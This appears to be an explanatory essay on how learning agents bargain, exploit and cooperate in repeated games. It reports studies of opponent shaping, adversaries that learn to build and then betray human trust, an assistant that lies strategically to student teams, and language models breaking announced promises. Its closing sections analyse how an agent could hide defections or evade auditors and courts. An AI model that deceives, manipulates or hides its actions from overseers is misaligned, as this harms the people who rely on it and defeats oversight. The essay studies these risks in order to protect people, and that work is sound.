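Bullying works against S++ but not against LAFF. As player 1, Bully earned 0.86 against S++, compared with the 0.75 that S++ earned against a copy of itself. Against LAFF, Bully earned only 0.61 in either position, while LAFF earned 0.77 and 0.74 with a copy of itself. But resisting Bully also lowered LAFF's own payoff. As player 1 against Bully, LAFF earned 0.55, while S++ gave in and earned 0.65.

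The table is itself a game in which two users each choose an algorithm to play for them. A pair of algorithms is in a learning equilibrium if neither user could earn more by switching to another algorithm. LAFF paired with itself is a learning equilibrium, and so is Bully paired with Q-learning. Each user would rather have Bully, but if both choose it, they earn less than 0.5 each, so the choice of algorithm resembles Chicken. DiGiovanni and Tewari think users could agree on LAFF more easily because they wouldn't have to settle who leads and who follows.

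LAFF's equilibrium with itself might not have held in a slightly different set of games, because a user whose partner chose LAFF would have lost only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on position, by choosing the learning algorithm M-Qubed instead. In three games, LAFF also kept falling short of its benchmarks when paired with Q-learning and with a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. The payoffs between LAFF and its partners aren't always fair either. As player 1 with Q-learning, LAFF earned 0.90 and Q-learning earned 0.66.

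No people took part, and each game lasted 200,000 rounds. At one round a minute for eight hours a day, a game that long would take a person more than a year. Even with a one-round memory, LAFF distinguishes up to 64 situations in a game with two moves per player, because its memory includes the random signals as well as the moves. A 50-round game is too short for all 64 to occur. For games with people, a designer would probably do better to keep the principle of enforcing a fair outcome and leave out most of the learning.

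### Steering a no-regret learner

A partner can sometimes gain more by changing its behavior partway through the game than by bullying throughout. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studied this for agents that minimize external regret.

A partner's commitment payoff is the most it could earn by fixing one way of playing, possibly with some randomness, and letting the agent respond. Deng and colleagues prove that a partner can earn almost this much from any no-regret agent, as long as none of the agent's moves is pointless. The partner only has to play the same way in every round until the agent learns to respond. In the Chicken game above, the commitment payoff is 1, so a partner can bully a no-regret agent like any other follower.

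In some games, a partner can do better still by exploiting how slowly the agent forgets. The next table slightly simplifies an example from Deng and colleagues and lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plays Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Partner plays Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The partner wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right. But if the partner plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Middle, and the partner loses 2 points. If the partner plays Bottom exactly half the time and the agent plays Right, the partner's gains and losses cancel out, so its commitment payoff is 0.

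Suppose the agent always plays the move that would have earned the most in total so far. Many no-regret algorithms, including common versions of Exp3, come close to this in a long game. Suppose also that the partner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Partner plays | Agent plays | Totals for Left, Middle and Right afterwards | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
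| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

During the first half, the partner's moves give Middle a low running total. In the second half, Middle is the agent's best move, but its total takes the rest of the game to recover, so the agent plays Right instead. The partner averages 0.9 points per round over the whole game.

The agent finishes with 0 points. It would not have earned more by playing any single move for the whole game, so its external regret is zero. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it could have earned 450 points by playing Middle. Swap regret includes such losses because it measures how much the agent could have gained by choosing one replacement for each move and playing it whenever it had played the original. An agent with low swap regret would have switched to Middle long before the end, and the partner's plan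 would have failed.

Deng and colleagues prove that in the long run a partner can't earn more than its commitment payoff from an agent with no swap regret. The same is true of any no-regret agent with only two moves, so steering offers no extra gain in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt. Steering matters more in settings with many options, such as auctions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes an earlier result in which a seller steers a buyer's algorithm into paying everything the goods are worth to the buyer.

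*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) later showed that a no-regret algorithm that a partner can't steer must also have no swap regret. However, this protection can take a long time to work. Hartline gives an example in which a mistake hurts the agent very little but helps the partner a lot. If the agent loses 0.01 points from the mistake and the partner gains 1, an agent with an average swap regret of 0.005 could be making it half the time, giving the partner 0.5 points per round.

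A partner may also struggle to find a good plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal way to steer these learners unless P equals NP, which is an open question in computer science. But the proof relies on games with very many moves, so it offers no protection in small games like the one above.

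Low swap regret no longer protects learning agents when a partner faces several of them at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace owner who deals with many sellers' pricing algorithms. The sellers can protect themselves with specially coordinated algorithms, but these must solve a problem in every round that may take impractically long in large games.

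An agent with low swap regret can still be bullied, even when it has only one partner. In Chicken, swerving is the best response to a partner who always holds course, so an agent with no swap regret will swerve. The agent needs a standard of fairness, as LAFF has, to refuse to give way.

### When two players disagree about what is fair

The main objection to enforcing fairness is that two players can hold different, equally reasonable standards of it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which both players earn nothing unless they make the same choice. For example, an agent and its partner might be able to work together on either of two projects.

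| | Partner chooses project A | Partner chooses project B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses project A | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Agent chooses project B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Project A has the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues measure each player's gain from zero, the payoff both get if they fail to coordinate, instead of from the maximin value. Project B is then the egalitarian solution, because its worse-off player gets 2, compared with 1 in Project A. The Nash bargaining solution is to spend half the time on each project, which gives average payoffs of 1.5 and 3. The product of these is 4.5, compared with 4 for either project alone.

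If the agent insists on B and the partner insists on A, both get nothing. LAFF would handle this badly. It measures gains from the maximin values, which are about 0.67 for the agent and 1.33 for the partner, so its egalitarian solution is to choose A in two rounds out of nine and B in the rest. This gives the agent about 1.78 points per round and the partner about 2.44. A partner who always chooses A because it has the higher total would look like a bully to LAFF, since the agent can earn at most 1. LAFF would therefore enforce its own mix, and the two would coordinate in only two rounds out of nine. Its last stage wouldn't end the conflict, because the maximin strategy chooses A two-thirds of the time. That would earn the partner about 2.67, so LAFF would detect exploitation and return to its mix. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold can prevent cooperation with partners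 who have other ideas of fairness.

Stastny and colleagues trained programs separately and then paired them. The programs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where the standards agree. In a repeated version of the project game, they did slightly worse when they had the same standard and much worse when their standards differed. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, one kind of agent sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished the partner.

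### Three ways to limit the conflict

Stastny and colleagues suggest giving an agent a list of several acceptable standards. If the partner's behavior fits a standard other than the one the agent is using, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes the partner only if it detects real defection. In their tests of the project game, coordination failed only between agents whose lists had no standard in common.

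A partner could exploit this flexibility by pretending to have a narrow idea of fairness. If the agent accepts either project and the partner accepts only A, they will always end up with A. Stastny and colleagues consider this a basic tradeoff, because the more standards of fairness an agent accepts, the easier it is to exploit.

In the post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a rule that avoids rewarding a partner for trying to exploit the agent. The agent may accept a bargain it considers unfair to itself, but only if the partner also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair.

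Suppose cooperation earns two players 12 points each and conflict earns them 8 each. The agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the partner thinks the agent should get 11 and the partner 13. If the agent accepted the partner's split, others would have a reason to make similar claims. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the partner, because the partner would have earned 12 by agreeing to the agent's terms. Both still earn more than the 8 they would get from conflict. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalizes this idea in a model where each player has a set of outcomes it considers fair.

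In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other thinks that player deserves. In the example, the agent would get 11 and the partner 12. But the partner would get 12 whatever it said about the agent's share, so it would lose nothing by saying the agent deserved only 9. Yudkowsky's rule wastes some points so that a player who makes such a claim gets less.

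When a game offers no suitable compromise, an agent can create one by sometimes refusing. A comment on another forum post, *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, describes agents that reject unfair offers at random, often enough that the more unfair an offer is, the less it earns the other side on average. The table applies this to a partner who always chooses project A.

| Agent's response | Agent's average | Partner's average |
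|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 1 | 4 |
| Always chooses B | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses A in 45% of rounds, at random | 0.45 | 1.8 |

If the agent chooses A 45% of the time, it earns something from the disagreement, but the partner would still do better to accept project B and earn 2. The agent could choose A in just under half of the rounds before insisting on A became profitable for the partner.

### Would these replies work with a person?

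Stastny and colleagues tested their proposal only with programs playing each other, and the two forum posts present arguments but no experiments. Evidence from earlier sections suggests that each approach would have problems with a human partner.

An agent with several standards has to work out which one the person is using. In the project game, someone who cares about the total makes the same choices as someone who just wants the 4 points. Many people also feel little guilt about exploiting a machine, so an agent that assumes everyone cares about the total would probably often get 1 point.

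People would find random refusals hard to understand. Wang and colleagues suspected that even 60 rounds may have been too few for players in the extortion experiments to learn a partly random rule. If the agent accepts someone's plan in 45% of rounds, that person might conclude that the agent is faulty or about to give in. The agent could explain its rule in advance, as GPT-5.2 did in its chats with people. But those people were playing a prisoner's dilemma, which has an obvious fair outcome, so their cooperation doesn't show that people would accept a standard they disagreed with.

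Yudkowsky's rule has a similar problem. His example assumes that the players know each other's code, but a person has no code to share and usually couldn't read the agent's. The agent would seem to the person to be throwing away points that both could have had. Some people would understand this, since many gave up money when facing an extortionate program. Others might see it as spite and retaliate.

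The rule also depends on what the person could get elsewhere. In an example from Yudkowsky, a seller accepts an unfairly low price but sells the buyer only half as many goods. The smaller sale doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the other half next door at the same low price. In an experiment, an agent can read its partner's payoffs from a table, but it would have to guess a real person's alternatives, and a bad guess could make a mild penalty harsh or ineffective.

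Talking about the disagreement may help more than any of these rules. In the experiments by Whiting and colleagues, people cooperated much more with the robot when it could propose plans. The robot still earned more than they did, so the proposals didn't ensure a fair split.

A long relationship also lets an agent test whether a person's standard is sincere. Someone who chooses project A because of its higher total should also accept a later project that gives the agent 4 points and the person 1. If that person then demands an equal split, the agent has good reason to stop accepting appeals to the total. The test needs only a few rounds, as long as some projects favor the agent and both sides roughly agree on what each project is worth.

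## Could a more capable agent turn these strategies against people?

A partner who knew how a no-regret learner adapts could steer it into hundreds of bad moves. An agent with a good model of how people learn might do the same to them. People's trust rises or falls depending on whether cooperation has benefited them, so an agent that can predict these changes can choose its current move to influence what the person does later. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It can benefit both sides, for example by teaching a wary person that cooperation is worthwhile, or only the agent, which might win someone's trust in order to exploit it.

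Unlike the leaders described earlier, a shaper can benefit from a partner's mistakes and slow learning. Godfather, for example, does best when its partner understands its threat perfectly.

### From LOLA to M-FOS

The first well-known shaping algorithm was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary "naive" learner works out which small change to its strategy would raise its payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same, then makes that change. LOLA assumes that its partner is about to make such a change too, and tries to maximize

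own payoff (own strategy, partner's strategy + partner's next learning step).

LOLA's own strategy affects its partner's next step. For example, if LOLA reciprocates, the partner earns more by cooperating more, so its next step is towards cooperation.

LOLA looks only one step ahead, and it needs to know or estimate its partner's strategy and learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents M-FOS, which needs no model of how its partner learns. M-FOS treats each repeated game as one move in a longer game, in which the partner updates its strategy 100 times. It learns by trial and error which series of strategies earns the most over the longer game.

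The table shows results from Lu and colleagues for a prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points added to each payoff to avoid negative numbers. The players then get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 1.02 | 1.02 |
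| LOLA | Naive learner | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 |

A naive learner earned more with LOLA than with another naive learner, so being shaped isn't always bad. M-FOS was a much worse partner. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortionate strategy and defection. The learner averaged 0.86, less than its maximin value of 1, because it changed its strategy in small steps and never caught up with M-FOS's switches.

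When two M-FOS agents played each other, neither could exploit the other, and they mostly settled on tit-for-tat. They had to be trained for this by playing naive learners first and then gradually switching to each other.

Language models can also learn to shape each other. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2, a small Google model. The learner updated after every 20-round game and the shaper only after every five games, so training rewarded the shaper for changing how the learner developed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting for 1 point each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 points and the remaining learner 0.10.

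Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs so that it valued mutual cooperation most, and the learner's average rose to 2.86. In a Stag Hunt, a shaper and a learner earned 3.96 each, compared with 1.30 for two ordinary learners. The same method helped or harmed the learner depending on the shaper's goal. But a learner that keeps cooperating for 0.10 points is a poor model of a person, who would notice the exploitation long before their payoff fell that low.

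### When both sides can extort

LOLA makes assumptions about how its partner learns, and other shapers need a partner that learns faster than they do. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without such assumptions or a faster-learning partner. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and read every earlier round before each move. In training, each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with randomly chosen fixed rules, without being told which kind of partner it had.

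Weis and colleagues explain this result by reproducing it in steps:

1. They trained an agent only with fixed rules. It learned to recognize its partner's rule during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They stopped this agent's training and trained a new agent to play against it. The new agent learned extortion, because an agent that adapts during the game can be pushed into accepting a bad deal.
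3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within games and then in the strategies they learned.

When the agents trained only with each other, or knew from the start who their partner was, they ended up defecting. They didn't need to work out their partner's strategy during play, so they didn't adapt in a way that a partner could exploit through extortion.

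This result is encouraging for agents that train together, but a person dealing with such an agent is in the position of the adapting agent in step 2. Step 3 requires pressure from both sides, and although people adapt during a relationship, they don't play thousands of practice games to learn how to extort the agent back. People have some protection, since many resisted extortionate programs even when it cost them money. But that resistance comes from reciprocity or a sense of fairness, and an agent can learn how much extortion people will tolerate.

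### An adversary that practised on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an agent that learned to steer people. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices, then had the agent practise on this network for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impossible with real people. They then tested the agent on new participants.

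In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could decide when. Its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares, and 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time. The adversary offered the other square's rewards mostly when people were unlikely to choose it, so people seldom saw those rewards. When an adversary trained on Q-learners was tested on the network that imitated people, the network chose the target square only 58% of the time, so this kind of steering depends on a good model of the person.

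The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person had 20 units to keep or send to the adversary. The adversary received triple the amount sent and returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it received. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make both players' total earnings equal. The first played with 209 people and the second with 155.

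The profit-seeking adversary earned significantly more than either the fair adversary or a program that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, returning as much as 75% to people who had sent very little. Later it cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

A made-up example shows why this pays. Suppose a person sends 10 units in every round, which become 30.

| Share the adversary returns | Person's total | Adversary's total |
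|---|---|---|
| Half in every round | 250 | 150 |
| Half for four rounds, a quarter for five, then nothing | 197.5 | 202.5 |

In the second row, the person ends up with slightly less than the 200 units they would have had by sending nothing. Real participants tended to send less after a poor repayment, which limits how much an adversary can take this way.

The fair adversary significantly reduced the gap in earnings, but equal earnings are a questionable standard here. When someone sent 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, which left both players with about 20. The person could have kept 20 without trusting anyone, so all the gain went to the adversary. Under the egalitarian solution, a person would send all 20 units and get back 40 of the resulting 60, so both players would gain 20.

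These games were short and the stakes were small, with each unit in the trust game worth one cent. Dezfouli and colleagues also didn't compare the profit-seeking adversary with a selfish human, who might use the same trick. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn to build and betray trust by practising on a model of people, but it doesn't show whether the trick would work for months on someone who can stop, think and ask a friend.

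### Who is easy to steer?

Some people seem much easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the two-square task and a test of attention. A simple model of each person's earlier choices predicted how strongly the adversary would affect them, with a correlation of 0.60 in absolute value, and 36% of people resisted the adversary. George and colleagues propose using such models to audit companies' systems by checking whether users' habits drift in ways that wouldn't happen naturally. An adversary could use the same prediction to choose its targets.

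Groups of people also have trouble protecting themselves. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. Each student divided points among the team members and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie, which it did by agreeing with the student who had been most accurate so far when that student was wrong.

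Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of the assistant, each with a different model of trust, and both lowered the teams' scores. The students reciprocated in a sense, giving less weight to the assistant's answers as its errors mounted, but too slowly to prevent the damage. The assistant needed some of their trust to keep doing harm, so it weighed the damage from each lie against the trust it would lose.

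### Lies between language models

An agent that can talk may not need a detailed model of its partner if the partner believes what it says. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep their word in six repeated games, each with five players and ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all prompted to maximize their own outcome.

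No model was honest or dishonest in every game. When all five players used the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 15% to 97% of its announcements, depending on the game, while Claude broke 0% to 62% and Llama broke 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the models' private plans. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal what caused the behavior.

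The clearest exploitation happened in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 points and the others get 1.8 each.

| One Llama agent with four agents of another model | Llama's average | Average for each of the others |
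|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

The table covers games in which Llama announced its order first. The other models always ordered the expensive dish, whatever they had announced. Judging from the payoffs, Llama ordered the cheap dish in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude, apparently because it relied on the others' announcements. It did even worse when it announced last and could read all the other announcements. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama was shown everyone's actual order after each round.

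Games between GPT-5.2 and Claude went differently. At first, both said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By round 3 they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout, so the ratings reflected how predictable the other agents were, not how well anyone was doing.

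Shi and colleagues' study didn't include people, and GPT-5.2 kept nearly all its promises when it chatted with people in the prisoner's dilemma. But those people could respond to a broken promise by defecting in the next round. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama could do little to punish the others except order the expensive dish too, which would still have left them with 2 points each.

### When does reciprocity stop protecting people?

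Reciprocity protects a person only if the agent needs that person's future cooperation and the person can detect and punish defection. The 5-3-1-0 dilemma shows how much each condition matters. Suppose the person plays grim trigger but detects each defection only with probability *d*. Let *P* be the agent's payoff per round once the person has stopped cooperating, which is 1 in the standard game.

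A defection gains the agent 2 points now. If the person detects it, the agent loses 3 − *P* points in every later round, and it can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. The threat therefore works only if

*d* × (3 − *P*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

The table gives the lowest δ at which the agent still does better to cooperate.

| Agent's payoff without the person's cooperation (*P*) | Person detects every defection | Person detects half | Person detects one in ten |
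|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 3 or more | Never | Never | Never |

A more capable agent may be able to change all three numbers. It can raise *P* by learning to do the person's job itself or by replacing the person with someone who hasn't heard about the defection. If it can find an equally cooperative replacement at once, *P* is at least 3 and no relationship is long enough to deter it. It can lower *d* by hiding what it does. At a δ of 0.9, hiding nine out of ten defections is enough to make defection profitable in the standard game. And if it knows when the relationship will end but the person doesn't, it can stop cooperating in the last round, as the profit-seeking adversary did in the trust game.

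The person's alternatives matter as well. Suppose the agent demands that the person always cooperate while it defects in some share of the rounds. In a long game, a person who can get 1 point per round by refusing does better to accept if the agent defects in less than two-thirds of rounds. If refusing is worth 2 points, the limit falls to one-third. If refusing is worth nothing, because the person has come to depend on the agent, they have no self-interested reason to refuse, however often the agent defects. Many people would refuse such a deal out of anger, but their refusal hurts the agent only if it still needs them.

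### Can institutions supply the missing incentives?

The opposing view is that people rarely have to rely on their own retaliation. A customer can't punish a large bank by defecting, yet banks usually return deposits because laws, courts and competitors give them reasons to.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply this idea to advanced AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In their model, humanity and an AI with different goals can each attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are proportional to 5, 3, 1 and 0, so in a single encounter both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, which would make peaceful trade worth more to them than conflict. An AI would then have something to lose and a reason to value future dealings with people.

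Penalties can work even without a shared future. Suppose a regulator detects a defection with probability *c* and fines the agent's owner *F* points. In the 5-3-1-0 game, the agent's side gains nothing by defecting against a cooperative person once *c* × *F* is at least 2. This condition contains neither δ nor *P*, so the fine protects people in the last round and people the agent could easily replace. If the regulator catches one defection in ten, the fine must be at least 20 points.

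Institutions can also protect people in other ways. An auditor with records from thousands of users might detect manipulation that one person can't easily tell from bad luck. Public complaints make it harder for an agent to replace the people it has cheated. A guaranteed income or a rival service leaves people better off if they refuse, much as Andon Labs's guaranteed pay protected Luna's clerks.

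These remedies still require somebody who can detect the agent's defections and penalize them. Salib and Goldstein assume that people could still successfully attack the AI. An AI that could deceive auditors or ignore courts would escape fines as well as a person's retaliation. Fines on owners also work only if the owners can change what their agents do. Companies can usually retrain or shut down the agents they run today, so the argument for institutions is much stronger for these agents than for one that nobody could control.
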